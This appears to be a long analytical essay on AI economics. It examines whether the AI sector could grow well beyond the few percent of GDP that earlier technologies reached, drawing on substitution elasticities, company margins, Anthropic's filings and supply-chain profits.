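Jones often points out that the 100-million-fold increase in transistors hasn't made people 100 million times more productive. This counts against a σ well above one, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 1. If σ were exactly one and computers had earned a steady 4 percent of income, that increase in computing would have roughly doubled output, and US income per person grew about 2.7-fold in fifty years. The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is better evidence that σ is below one, though software's share kept rising as its price fell.

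σ may also be higher over long periods. Drivers could barely cut their fuel use in the 1970s until they replaced their cars, and a company may need years to find ways around a shortage of some skill. Matthew Barnett has argued that remote work can replace other work very easily, with a σ far above one. In that case, a huge supply of AI workers would raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that today's average σ can't show whether a bottleneck exists.

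Suppose, for example, that companies can replace most business trips with video calls but can't replace plumbers. Measured today, remote work looks like a good substitute for in-person work because companies are still replacing trips. Once they have replaced all the trips they can, more remote work won't help with plumbing. The average σ would therefore fall just when the supply of remote work became enormous. This reply is convincing, but it shows only that a bottleneck could exist.

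### The automation estimates

In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate the key "weak link" in their results. They asked it, for example, what percentage of a car factory's painting was automated in 1957. They told it to use reputable empirical sources, but they have not yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary. Their list of tasks also includes only those that existed in 1950, so newer work such as maintaining websites counts at most as a new way of doing an old task.

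The results depend heavily on these labels. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the share of productivity growth removed by freezing automation would fall from 87 percent to a few percent. Changing σ has a smaller effect. At 0.1, freezing automation removes at least 57 percent of productivity growth. At 0.5, it removes 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

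The formula for the gains from unlimited software and cognitive work uses only a share of income and a value for σ, not the labels. Errors in the labels therefore undermine the history and the simulations much more than the argument that cheap tasks lose share.

### Redesigning work around a bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, businesses choose between people and machines for each task, but they can't change the list of tasks as real businesses can. Factory owners got most of the benefit of electric motors by rebuilding their factories, and companies are likely to reorganise around AI too.

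*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models companies that can hand AI a chain of consecutive steps and have a worker check only the final result. If a report takes five steps and each check takes ten minutes, checking only the finished report takes ten minutes instead of 50. This greatly reduces the human time a task needs. Companies also redraw jobs, because a worker who needs many skills costs more per hour on every task. But each company in the model must still combine AI management with manual work in fixed proportions, so manual work can still limit its output.

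Inventors may also focus on the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion, but Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the rewards for fixing a bottleneck would draw research towards it. He adds that AI may work more like an extra supply of workers than like a better machine, and that people often share a task with AI instead of handing it over. Each of these changes would speed up growth.

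Companies also had strong reasons to automate their most expensive remaining tasks in the past, and the historical automation rate already reflects that. The objection is strongest if AI makes research better at finding ways around bottlenecks, because then the past 70 years are a poor guide. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, but at least one model goes further. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues show growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

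### Machines may take the remaining tasks sooner

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because general-purpose robots will be able to learn physical work the way language models learned cognitive work. On that view, σ stops mattering for human labour, the remaining limits are things like energy, and the economy grows at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

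In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Benjamin Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything and keeps creating bottlenecks that only people can solve. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a US government race in 2005. Both arguments rely on machines that could each do only a few things, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if someone built a machine that could learn most jobs.

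Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when such robots will arrive. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times.

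## What would let AI take a much larger share?

AI could take a much larger share of output because it may replace workers. Electricity, telephones and computers made workers more productive, but people still had to do most of the work. If AI replaces workers, its potential market would be the wage bill, the largest item in GDP, instead of what people will spend on one more product.

Korinek and McKelvey make this argument to explain why AI may not follow semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed small while their quality-adjusted output grew enormously. People had limited time and attention for using better chips and free online services, so the size of the activities these helped with limited their effect on the economy. That limit could stop applying if AI learns to do cognitive work in general and, with better robots, physical work too. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which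 ties him to a company with an interest in the question.

AI differs from earlier technologies partly in degree. Tractors replaced farm hands, and automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do most of the tasks in US private business. But each machine could do only a few tasks, and the people it displaced moved to work that machines couldn't do. For the wage-bill argument to hold, a single technology would have to take over most of the jobs that displaced workers move to.

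### A market of $30 trillion

Anthropic intended to give investors a figure of over $30 trillion for its "total addressable market", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn in a year if it made every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly based its figure on all the work that AI models could do, whereas companies usually start from what customers already spend on a category such as business software.

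Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because it nearly equals US GDP. Anthropic sells worldwide, so world GDP of about $120 trillion is a fairer comparison. The figure is still a quarter of that, which is an enormous share for one industry.

The figure's main weakness is that it values work at what people now earn for doing it. Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract, and AI can do the same review for $5. The company will then spend less on reviews unless it orders at least 20 times as many. Wachter and Wachter make a similar calculation from the predictions of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the average for cognitive workers, and arrive at $52 trillion a year. But the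 United States has only about 160 million workers now, and 300 million more would probably each add much less than today's average.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, is also sceptical. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he calls the $22 trillion AI market that bankers estimated for Elon Musk's company xAI "fiction". Damodaran instead starts from what companies spend, according to a summary by the investor Roger Montgomery. Listed companies worldwide had operating costs of about $65 trillion in 2025, and American employees earned about $13 trillion. AI can't replace materials such as rubber or wheat, so its market is mostly the part of those costs that pays for labour. If companies use AI only as a tool for their workers, they will spend a small fraction of their budgets on it.

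Damodaran also estimated the revenue that would justify investors' valuations of AI companies. At a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic would need nearly $1.2 trillion in annual revenue once the market matures, assuming that takes ten years. At a combined value of $5 trillion and with lower profit margins, AI companies together would need $5 trillion a year. If world GDP grows 4 or 5 percent a year at current prices, $5 trillion would be just under 3 percent of it in ten years. Investors could therefore be right about what AI companies are worth even if AI's share stays within the range of earlier technologies.

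### When AI's price stops falling

Today, buyers compare a new AI model with last year's model, and the price of a fixed level of performance falls by more than 90 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey argue that if AI can do most jobs, buyers will compare its price with a worker's wage. AI's price may then fall more slowly or rise, and growth in its capacity would raise GDP much more directly.

AI could take a much larger share if computing power is scarce. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to supply and can do the work of an accountant who costs $50 an hour. Companies would want far more chips than exist, and they would bid the rent up towards $50. While the rent stayed near that level, the AI sector's income would grow as fast as the number of chips.

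But a $50 rent on a chip that costs $3 an hour would be extremely profitable, so companies would build more chips and data centres until the rent came down. The accountant's $50 wage would fall too, because as more chips did accounting, its price would drop, and accountants would have to accept less or find other work. So wages set the price of AI only while chips are scarce. Once chips are plentiful, anyone who competes with AI has to match its price, and today's wage bill no longer measures the size of AI's market.

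How long the scarcity lasts depends on how quickly companies can build chip factories, data centres and power stations. Korinek and McKelvey note that the price of compute has been rising and that businesses are rapidly adopting AI tools for programming. Both trends could keep lower prices from offsetting growth in spending on AI.

### What the argument requires of AI

AI can gain share as it gets cheaper only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between its work and everything else is above one. With σ at 3, for example, a tenfold fall in AI's relative price would raise its share from 1 percent to about 50 percent. In a single task, such as transcribing a meeting, σ is probably very high. According to the weak-links argument, it is likely to be much lower across the economy as long as some necessary tasks need people.

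To take a much larger share of output, AI would have to keep learning new kinds of work, and economists disagree about how far this can go. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu separates easy tasks from hard ones. An easy task, such as working out a tax bill, has a clear measure of success and a simple path to it. Success at a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring someone, depends on the context and may be difficult to judge even afterwards. Acemoglu thinks AI will affect only about 5 percent of output within ten years. Korinek instead thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty, and that AI will master harder ones as developers use more computing power and data.

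Acemoglu published his 5 percent estimate in 2024, before coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, sharply increased AI companies' revenue. The estimate now looks low. But tests can show whether software is correct, so progress in software is weaker evidence about tasks without such tests.

If, as Jones and Tonetti assume, cognitive work and other human work each account for about a third of output, AI would need robots to take the share that goes to other human work. AI Frontiers notes that robots still struggle to fold laundry and wash dishes. And much of the income from automating physical work would go to robot makers, which the national accounts classify as manufacturing.

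AI also needs a supply chain that employs few people. Suppose 40 cents of every dollar spent on AI ultimately pays workers, including chip designers and the electricians who wire data centres. To double its output, the chain would need twice as many of these workers, or twice as much work from each. If it couldn't get that extra labour, their wages would rise and AI's growth would slow.

Nobody seems to have measured how much labour the whole AI supply chain uses. In the AI sector that Korinek and McKelvey imagine as an island, labour received only about 4 percent of income in 2025, but most of that figure is an assumption. They set the pay of people who build and run AI services at 10 percent of spending on the compute that serves users, a ratio loosely based on consumer web companies. They also left out the researchers who build the models and everyone who makes the chips, buildings and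 power stations. Labour's share of income across the whole supply chain is probably much higher.

### Growth when machines do all the work

In standard growth models, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the number of people to work with the machines is limited. If machines could do everything people do, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and the owners could spend part of the extra output on still more machines:

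growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the owners invest 40 percent of that, and 10 percent of the machines wear out. The economy then grows 10 percent a year. If the machines also do research that doubles the output from each dollar of machines, growth rises to 30 percent.

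In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments for growth about ten times as fast as today's. They find such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but they don't think the evidence justifies high confidence.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by difficulty and assumes that growing computing power automates harder and harder ones. If the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually do them all, and wages rise for a while and then collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can keep rising. According to AI Frontiers, economic growth reaches 18 percent a year in Korinek's scenarios.

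Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary work, which growth doesn't require. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in line with computing power, while a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing that could do the same job. Labour's share of income tends towards zero because the rest of the economy outgrows wages. If total wages stayed constant while output grew 10 percent a year, labour's share would halve about every seven years.

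These papers mostly derive what full automation would do, so they are weak evidence that it will happen soon. They also concern the income of all machines and computing, not the AI sector's share of output, and businesses in other sectors would own many of the machines. Land, energy and raw materials would remain scarce, and their owners could take a growing share.

### What the investment boom implies

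Wachter and Wachter instead calculate how productive AI must be to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, which implies that the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. They expect the companies to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, enough to replace what wears out and increase the amount of equipment about 2.7-fold. In their model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies will lose money unless AI makes the sector about 2.7 times as productive.

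The estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion, or 44 percent of the total, although none of the companies had published a forecast for that year. The same arithmetic gives a jump of about 2.0 if it includes only the spending from 2024 to 2026.

Wachter and Wachter then add a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities below aren't based on evidence about AI. The AI sector's share in their model is 3.1 percent before the boom.

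| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.0% | 5% | $441 billion | 141 gigawatts |
| One | 50% | 19.0% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 380 gigawatts |
| Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 1,020 gigawatts |

The model adds AI output to all other output as if they were the same product, so AI's relative price never falls, however much AI the economy produces. By contrast, the relative price of computers fell by more than 90 percent as their volume grew.

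The 8 percent share depends on this assumption less than it might seem. Companies decide how much to invest based on the revenue they expect, which is price times quantity. If they expect AI's price to fall, a 2.7-fold increase in equipment still implies that they expect about 2.7 times the revenue, from an even larger increase in quantity. AI's share would still be about 8 percent if their revenue forecasts are right.

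The larger shares depend heavily on it, because they come from future jumps in productivity that current investment doesn't yet reflect. The table below starts from an 8 percent share and multiplies AI's output by 2.7 once or twice, with other output unchanged. It is approximate, because companies would also build less if they expected prices to fall.

| σ between AI and other output | AI's share after one further jump | AI's share after two |
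|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, as in the model | 19% | 39% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 14% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 2% |

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI and physical work may be complements, and say their uncertainty about further jumps allows for this. But if σ is below one, AI's share shrinks even when the jumps arrive, and none of their scenarios includes this outcome.

Their starting point is also high. A 3.1 percent share before the boom means the AI sector produced about $870 billion a year, whereas Korinek and McKelvey put its contribution at $42 billion in 2023. Much of the 3.1 percent comes from the five companies' business outside AI. The shares also leave out growth in the rest of the economy. If other output grew by 19 percent, which Wachter and Wachter consider normal for these seven years, the shares would be roughly 7, 16 and 35 percent.

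The method also depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers may be too optimistic, as the builders of fibre-optic networks were in the late 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, each hoping to win most of them. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So every company seems to expect a large jump, but the market may be too small for all of them.

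Electricity could be another limit. Running 1,020 gigawatts of computing capacity all year would take about 8,900 billion kWh, more than twice what Americans used in 2024. Wachter and Wachter assume a gigawatt of capacity costs $12.5 billion, but they cite another estimate of up to $40 billion. At $40 billion, the same money would buy less than a third as much capacity.

### Britain's escape from land

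The Industrial Revolution is the best-known example of an economy escaping its dependence on a scarce input. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses data on English wages, population, land rents and capital to date the start of productivity growth to around 1600. Before then, wages rose only when the population fell, because each worker then had more of the limited land. Growth sped up sharply around 1800, and wages rose more in the next 60 years than in the previous 200.

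Much of that acceleration came from land becoming less important in production. Between 1750 and 1800, the population grew by about 45 percent, yet wages only stagnated and land rents hardly rose. In medieval times, an increase that large would have cut wages by more than a quarter and raised rents steeply. Coal is a likely reason for the change, because it supplied heat and power without the woodland and pasture that firewood and horses needed.

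Labour may now limit growth, as land did before coal and steam replaced it. If AI could replace workers in the same way, growth might speed up even if productivity improved no faster within each line of work.

But the British precedent is better evidence that AI could speed up growth than that it could become a huge sector. Between 1700 and 1851, British industry's share of output fell slightly even as its production rose sharply. The whole economy also grew by only about 1.3 percent a year, which is slow compared with forecasts for AI-driven growth.

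Replacing labour would probably be harder than replacing land, because land mainly supplied food, fuel and materials, while people do thousands of different jobs. Britain also eased its land shortage by importing food, but the world can't import workers.

When land stopped limiting growth, wages rose because the economy still needed workers. If AI replaced labour, the gains would go to whoever owned the inputs that were still scarce, such as chips, energy or land.

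### Tripling every year

If the revenue of the leading AI companies kept tripling every year, it would match today's world GDP in about six years, according to an estimate by You and Bye. They argue from this that within six years, either the growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, though they don't consider the estimate a reasonable forecast.

The table starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue of $131 billion in October and November 2026. It compares each year's revenue with today's world GDP of $120 trillion.

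| Years of tripling | Revenue | Relative to today's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.13 trillion | 0.1% |
| 1 | $0.4 trillion | 0.3% |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 3 | $3.5 trillion | 3% |
| 4 | $11 trillion | 9% |
| 5 | $32 trillion | 27% |
| 6 | $96 trillion | 80% |

Even if AI companies' revenue tripled every year, it would stay below 3 percent of world GDP until late 2029. Two more years of tripling would therefore be consistent with AI becoming either an ordinary technology sector or an exceptional one. Revenue also overstates these companies' share of output, because much of it pays for goods and services they buy from others.

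Growth already seems to be slowing. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of 11-fold a year. It then reached $105 billion by August, a pace of about 7-fold a year, and $131 billion roughly three months later, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. These rates are rough, because You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts behind the earlier figures are uncertain.

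Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Four quarters at that rate would still more than quadruple its revenue. Mowshowitz considers the quarter disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames it largely on stronger competition from other companies' models. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

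AI revenue growth has surged and then slowed before. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then tripled in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have set off a similar surge in 2026. Growth could slow again unless AI reaches further thresholds, such as completing large projects or automating office work outside programming. You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually even if its abilities stopped improving in August 2027, as long as the two companies' revenue had passed $300 billion a year by then. A trillion dollars is about 0.8 percent of today's world GDP.

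## Would AI companies collect the income from the work AI does?

AI could do a large share of a country's work while the AI sector earned a small share of the country's output, because the sector's income depends on both how much work AI does and what customers pay for it.

### The price of the work

Suppose cognitive work accounts for a third of output and AI takes over half of it. People used to earn a sixth of output, or 16.7 percent, for doing that half. If AI does it for 10 percent of the human cost, the AI sector earns about 1.7 percent of output. At 60 percent of the human cost, it earns 10 percent. The formula is:

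AI's share of output = cognitive work's share × fraction that AI does × AI's price relative to the human cost

| Fraction of cognitive work that AI does | At 10% of human cost | At 30% | At 60% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.8% | 2.5% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Half | 1.7% | 5% | 10% | 16.7% |
| All | 3.3% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |

AI does the same amount of work throughout the middle row, but the AI sector grows from about the size of US telecommunications and broadcasting at the left end to the size of manufacturing at 60 percent of the human cost.

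The table assumes that customers order no more work than before and that total output at current prices stays the same. If AI companies charged 10 percent of the human cost, customers would have to order six times as much work for the sector to earn as much as it would by charging 60 percent.

"Human cost" here means what people charge today, because wages may fall too. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which the wages of workers AI can replace fall along with the price of AI.

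### What sets the price

The most customers will pay for AI's work is what a person would charge, minus the cost of checking it. Suppose an analyst charges $100 for a report, the computing for an AI version costs $5, and checking that version costs $15. A company with the only suitable model could charge up to $85. If a second company offers an equally good model, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and the price moves towards $5.

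If checking a report costs $15 with one company's model and $5 with a better one, the better model's owner can charge up to $10 more per report. So the leading company's price depends on its lead over the next-best model, and the analyst's wage affects the price only if there is no good rival.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push the price down further. Many cloud companies can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. Model makers in China already face severe price competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, charges $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output for V4.1 Flash at off-peak times, according to 卜's *中国AI价值链的微笑曲线*, an article on a Bank of America report. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, or about 67 and 83 times as much.

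The two models aren't equally capable, and the cheaper one may need more attempts and more checking. But Anthropic can charge a premium only while customers think the better answers are worth it.

Switching costs also matter. Sending a request to a different model is fairly easy, but a company may also have to retest its software, retrain its staff and move its data. Anthropic's contracts suggest that its customers can leave easily. Many let customers cut their usage or end the contract with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, while Anthropic had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing.

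Customers can still stay without a contract. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. It argues that switching costs last longer than any model's lead on benchmarks. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, when rivals had stronger models, is evidence against this. Both could be true if existing customers keep their tools but send new work elsewhere.

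### Margins and market shares

A few companies earn most of the revenue from AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned a little over half of the generative AI market's revenue in August. According to You and Bye, every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. That comparison leaves out Google, which also sells many other things.

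Anthropic's prices are far above the direct cost of serving its customers, so competition has not yet pushed them down to the cost of computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers. That left 85 percent of revenue, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

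But Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. If it stopped this research spending, rivals would soon have better models and it would have to cut its prices. Its margin after all operating costs except stock-based pay and charitable charges was 15 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

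Price competition has had a modest effect so far. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned.

Investors are betting that margins will hold up. PitchBook calculates that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic requires gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If margins were below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. Even $450 billion is under 0.4 percent of today's world GDP.

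### How much do innovators usually keep?

Innovators have historically kept very little of the value they created. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates the extra profits that US businesses outside farming earned from innovation between 1948 and 2001. It concludes that producers kept a "minuscule fraction" of the gains and consumers got most of them. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports Nordhaus's estimate of the producers' share as about 2.2 percent. Innovators kept about 7 percent at first, but this advantage wore away.

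Suppose an AI company charges $10 for a task that used to cost $100, and supplying it costs the company $8, including a normal return for investors. Society gains $92, because the task now uses $8 of resources instead of $100. The company keeps $2 of that gain, or 2.2 percent, and the customer keeps $90. If AI did half of all cognitive work on these terms, the AI sector's revenue would be 1.7 percent of output, and its profits above the normal return would be about 0.3 percent. Customers would save 15 percent of output.

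Nordhaus's percentage is a share of the gains. It can't be used directly as a forecast of AI's share of output, because the AI sector's output also includes wages and the normal return on its computers.

An AI company can also have a high margin and still keep a small share of the gains. If the same $10 task cost only $1.50 to supply, the company would have an 85 percent margin but keep about 9 percent of the gains, before paying for research.

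Investors have overestimated innovators' share before. Nordhaus worked through an example in which productivity growth in the "new economy" of computing and the internet jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year after 1995. If its companies had kept 90 percent of the gains, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, after which share prices collapsed.

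The 2.2 percent figure is an average across the economy, and some companies have kept far more. It also comes from a period when no single technology could do a large part of all work. It is a reasonable starting point for AI, but a company with a lasting lead over its rivals could keep much more.

### Profits along the supply chain

AI companies pass much of their revenue to suppliers. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second, according to the research firm Sacra.

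Chip makers have kept a large part of what they are paid. Most of the margins below come from 虎嗅网's *一万亿美元砸向AI，真正赚到钱的只有这三类公司* (2026), an analysis of spending on AI infrastructure. The margin for the Chinese model maker MiniMax comes from 袁's *AI算力竞逐 谁在赚钱谁在烧钱？* (2026), a review of Chinese companies' half-year reports. Anthropic's margin accounts only for the cost of serving customers.

| Company | What it sells | Gross margin |
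|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | about 75% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 66% |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory | 75–85% |
| Arista | Network switches | 62–64% |
| Anthropic | AI models | 85% |
| MiniMax | AI models | 17.9% |

An Nvidia B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. 袁 found that AI profits in China shrink at each step from chips to data centres, then models, then applications. Chips make up 40 to 55 percent of the cost of producing tokens, so if competition pushed the price of AI down to that cost, about half of what customers paid would go towards chips. Bank of America's analysts also think Chinese profits are concentrated in chips and the largest cloud platforms. Independent model makers are squeezed between them, because customers switch easily and rivals copy quickly.

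In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, Tunguz (2026) reaches a different result for the American supply chain. He estimates that companies selling AI applications get 40 percent of gross profit, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips get 28 percent, and companies that run models for customers get 24 percent. That leaves 8 percent for everyone else, such as data-centre landlords.

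Much of the difference comes from two of Tunguz's choices. He assumes that applications have a 40 percent margin. If their margin were 20 percent and they paid the same prices for AI, they would get only about 20 percent of the profits. He also measures profit before depreciation on chips, which is the main cost for companies that rent chips out. Much of those companies' 28 percent share therefore repays what they spent at Nvidia, and their profits are thin according to the analysis behind most of the table.

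National accountants draw this line differently from investors. They don't subtract the price of a new chip from a cloud company's value added, because the chip is an investment. The rent the company charges for the chip counts as output of the AI sector, even if most of that rent pays off the chip. High chip prices can therefore raise the AI sector's share of output while leaving its companies with little profit.

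Power companies collect much less. Electricity cost about 4 percent of the value of what US AI data centres and labs produced in 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. That share could rise if power became the scarcest input. Engineers and researchers could also gain. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the wages of people who are needed to build AI, and whom AI can't replace, rise faster than GDP.

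### Companies that use AI, and their customers

A company that uses AI can keep the savings until its competitors do the same. Suppose an insurer pays staff $100 million a year to handle claims, and AI can do the work for $10 million. At first the insurer's profit rises by $90 million. When other insurers make the same change, they compete by cutting premiums, and the $90 million goes to policyholders.

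By then, the insurer's value added has fallen by $100 million and the AI sector's has risen by up to $10 million. Policyholders spend the other $90 million on something else, such as holidays or health care, so those sectors gain most of the share that insurance lost.

A business can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. It then buys nothing from an AI company, and the national accounts count the model's work in the business's own industry, as they do with software that a bank writes for itself.

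### Could prices stay close to wages?

AI companies could earn much more if there were few of them. Training a model is expensive, but a company can spread the cost over any number of customers, which favours large companies. Jackson and Kanik cite 2025 work by Korinek and Jai Vipra on how this could concentrate the market. In Jackson and Kanik's own model, a monopolist charges more than competing companies would, so businesses adopt AI more slowly and fewer workers lose their tasks.

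A monopoly could therefore give the AI sector a larger share of output even if AI did less work. In the table of AI's possible shares, a monopolist that did a quarter of cognitive work at 60 percent of the human cost would earn 5 percent of output, while competing companies that did all of it at 10 percent would earn 3.3 percent. The monopolist could charge that much only if open-weight models stayed well behind its own, because otherwise customers would use them instead.

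Scarce computing power could also keep prices high, even with several sellers. If every leading company is short of computing power, none gains much by cutting its price, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. Each can then charge according to what the work is worth. According to the economist DeLong, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, expects chips and power to be scarce through at least 2027 and considers open models noticeably worse for serious knowledge work. The chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba expects the shortage to last until at least 2030, according to 袁.

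The owners of scarce computers get much of the benefit, and they may not be the companies that make the models. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which its filing describes as costing "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Partly as a result, an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic has since raised its total commitments, mostly for compute, to about $895 billion. If AI prices fall before those contracts end, Anthropic will bear the loss because it will still have to pay its suppliers.

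Past chip shortages ended when manufacturers built more factories. Memory makers have gone through this cycle for about forty years, and prices for one type of memory had already begun to weaken by July 2026.

### Selling the finished work

An AI company could instead compete with its own customers. Suppose a law firm charges $100 to review a contract and pays an AI company $5 for the model it uses. If the AI company reviewed contracts itself and charged $80, it would collect 16 times as much per contract.

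This works only if other law firms can't get a model nearly as good. Otherwise they will charge less than $80, and the price will fall towards the cost of the work. The strategy suits a company that is far ahead and keeps its best model to itself, but that company would give up the revenue from selling the model to law firms. The closest example so far is coding, where Anthropic sells its own agent, Claude Code, as well as access to its models. Claude Code is still mostly a tool for programmers, so it is weak evidence of whether an AI company could run a law firm.

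Entry would also make the AI sector harder to measure, because statisticians classify businesses by their main activity. The table shows where the value added would appear, ignoring other purchases.

| Who reviews the contract | Value added in legal services | Value added in the AI or software sector |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm that rents AI for $5 | $95 | $5 |
| AI company, through a separate legal business | $80 | $0 |
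| AI company, as part of its software business | $0 | $80 |

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists the company under industry code 7372, which covers packaged software. That code describes the whole company for investors, but the national accounts generally classify each workplace separately. If Anthropic opened a law office, its shareholders would own a software company with a legal business, and the national accounts would count the office's output as legal services.

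## What evidence would show that the pattern is breaking?

If AI meets the limits that held back electricity, telecommunications and computing, its output share should level off at a few percent. If it replaces workers on a large scale, the share should keep rising. Seven kinds of data would differ between the two cases, some of them long before AI reached a tenth of GDP. The times in the last column are rough judgements.

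| Indicator | If AI meets the old limits | If AI breaks the pattern | Time before the signal is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | Levels off below about 5% | Passes 5% while AI's price keeps falling | 2–5 years |
| Response of spending to price | Price cuts leave spending flat or lower | Price cuts keep raising spending | 1–3 years |
| AI's price relative to wages | Falls to a small fraction of wages | Stays close to wages after new chip factories open | 3–5 years |
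| Labour's share of income | Falls in exposed industries, changes little overall | Falls by a point or more a year overall | about 5 years |
| Labour in the AI supply chain | Staff numbers or pay rise with output | Output grows many times with few extra staff | 3–5 years |
| Prices in sectors AI can't do | Rise faster, and these sectors gain share | Rise while these sectors lose share, or fall as robots take over | 5–10 years |
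| Output per hour | Grows up to a point a year faster | Grows several points a year faster | 1–2 years for several points, 10 or more for less |

### AI's share of output

Utilities peaked at 3.2 percent of US GDP, and computing hardware, software and online services together made up 5.3 percent in 2023. AI's share was about 0.8 percent in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey. If the AI sector's output at current prices kept growing 145 percent a year, as it did in their estimates for 2024 and 2025, its share would pass 5 percent in 2028. If output grew 50 percent a year instead, the share would reach that level around 2030.

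AI's share of output would have to rise while its quality-adjusted price falls. A chip shortage could push AI past 5 percent, much as the oil shocks quadrupled oil's share of world GDP, but the share would probably drop back once supply caught up.

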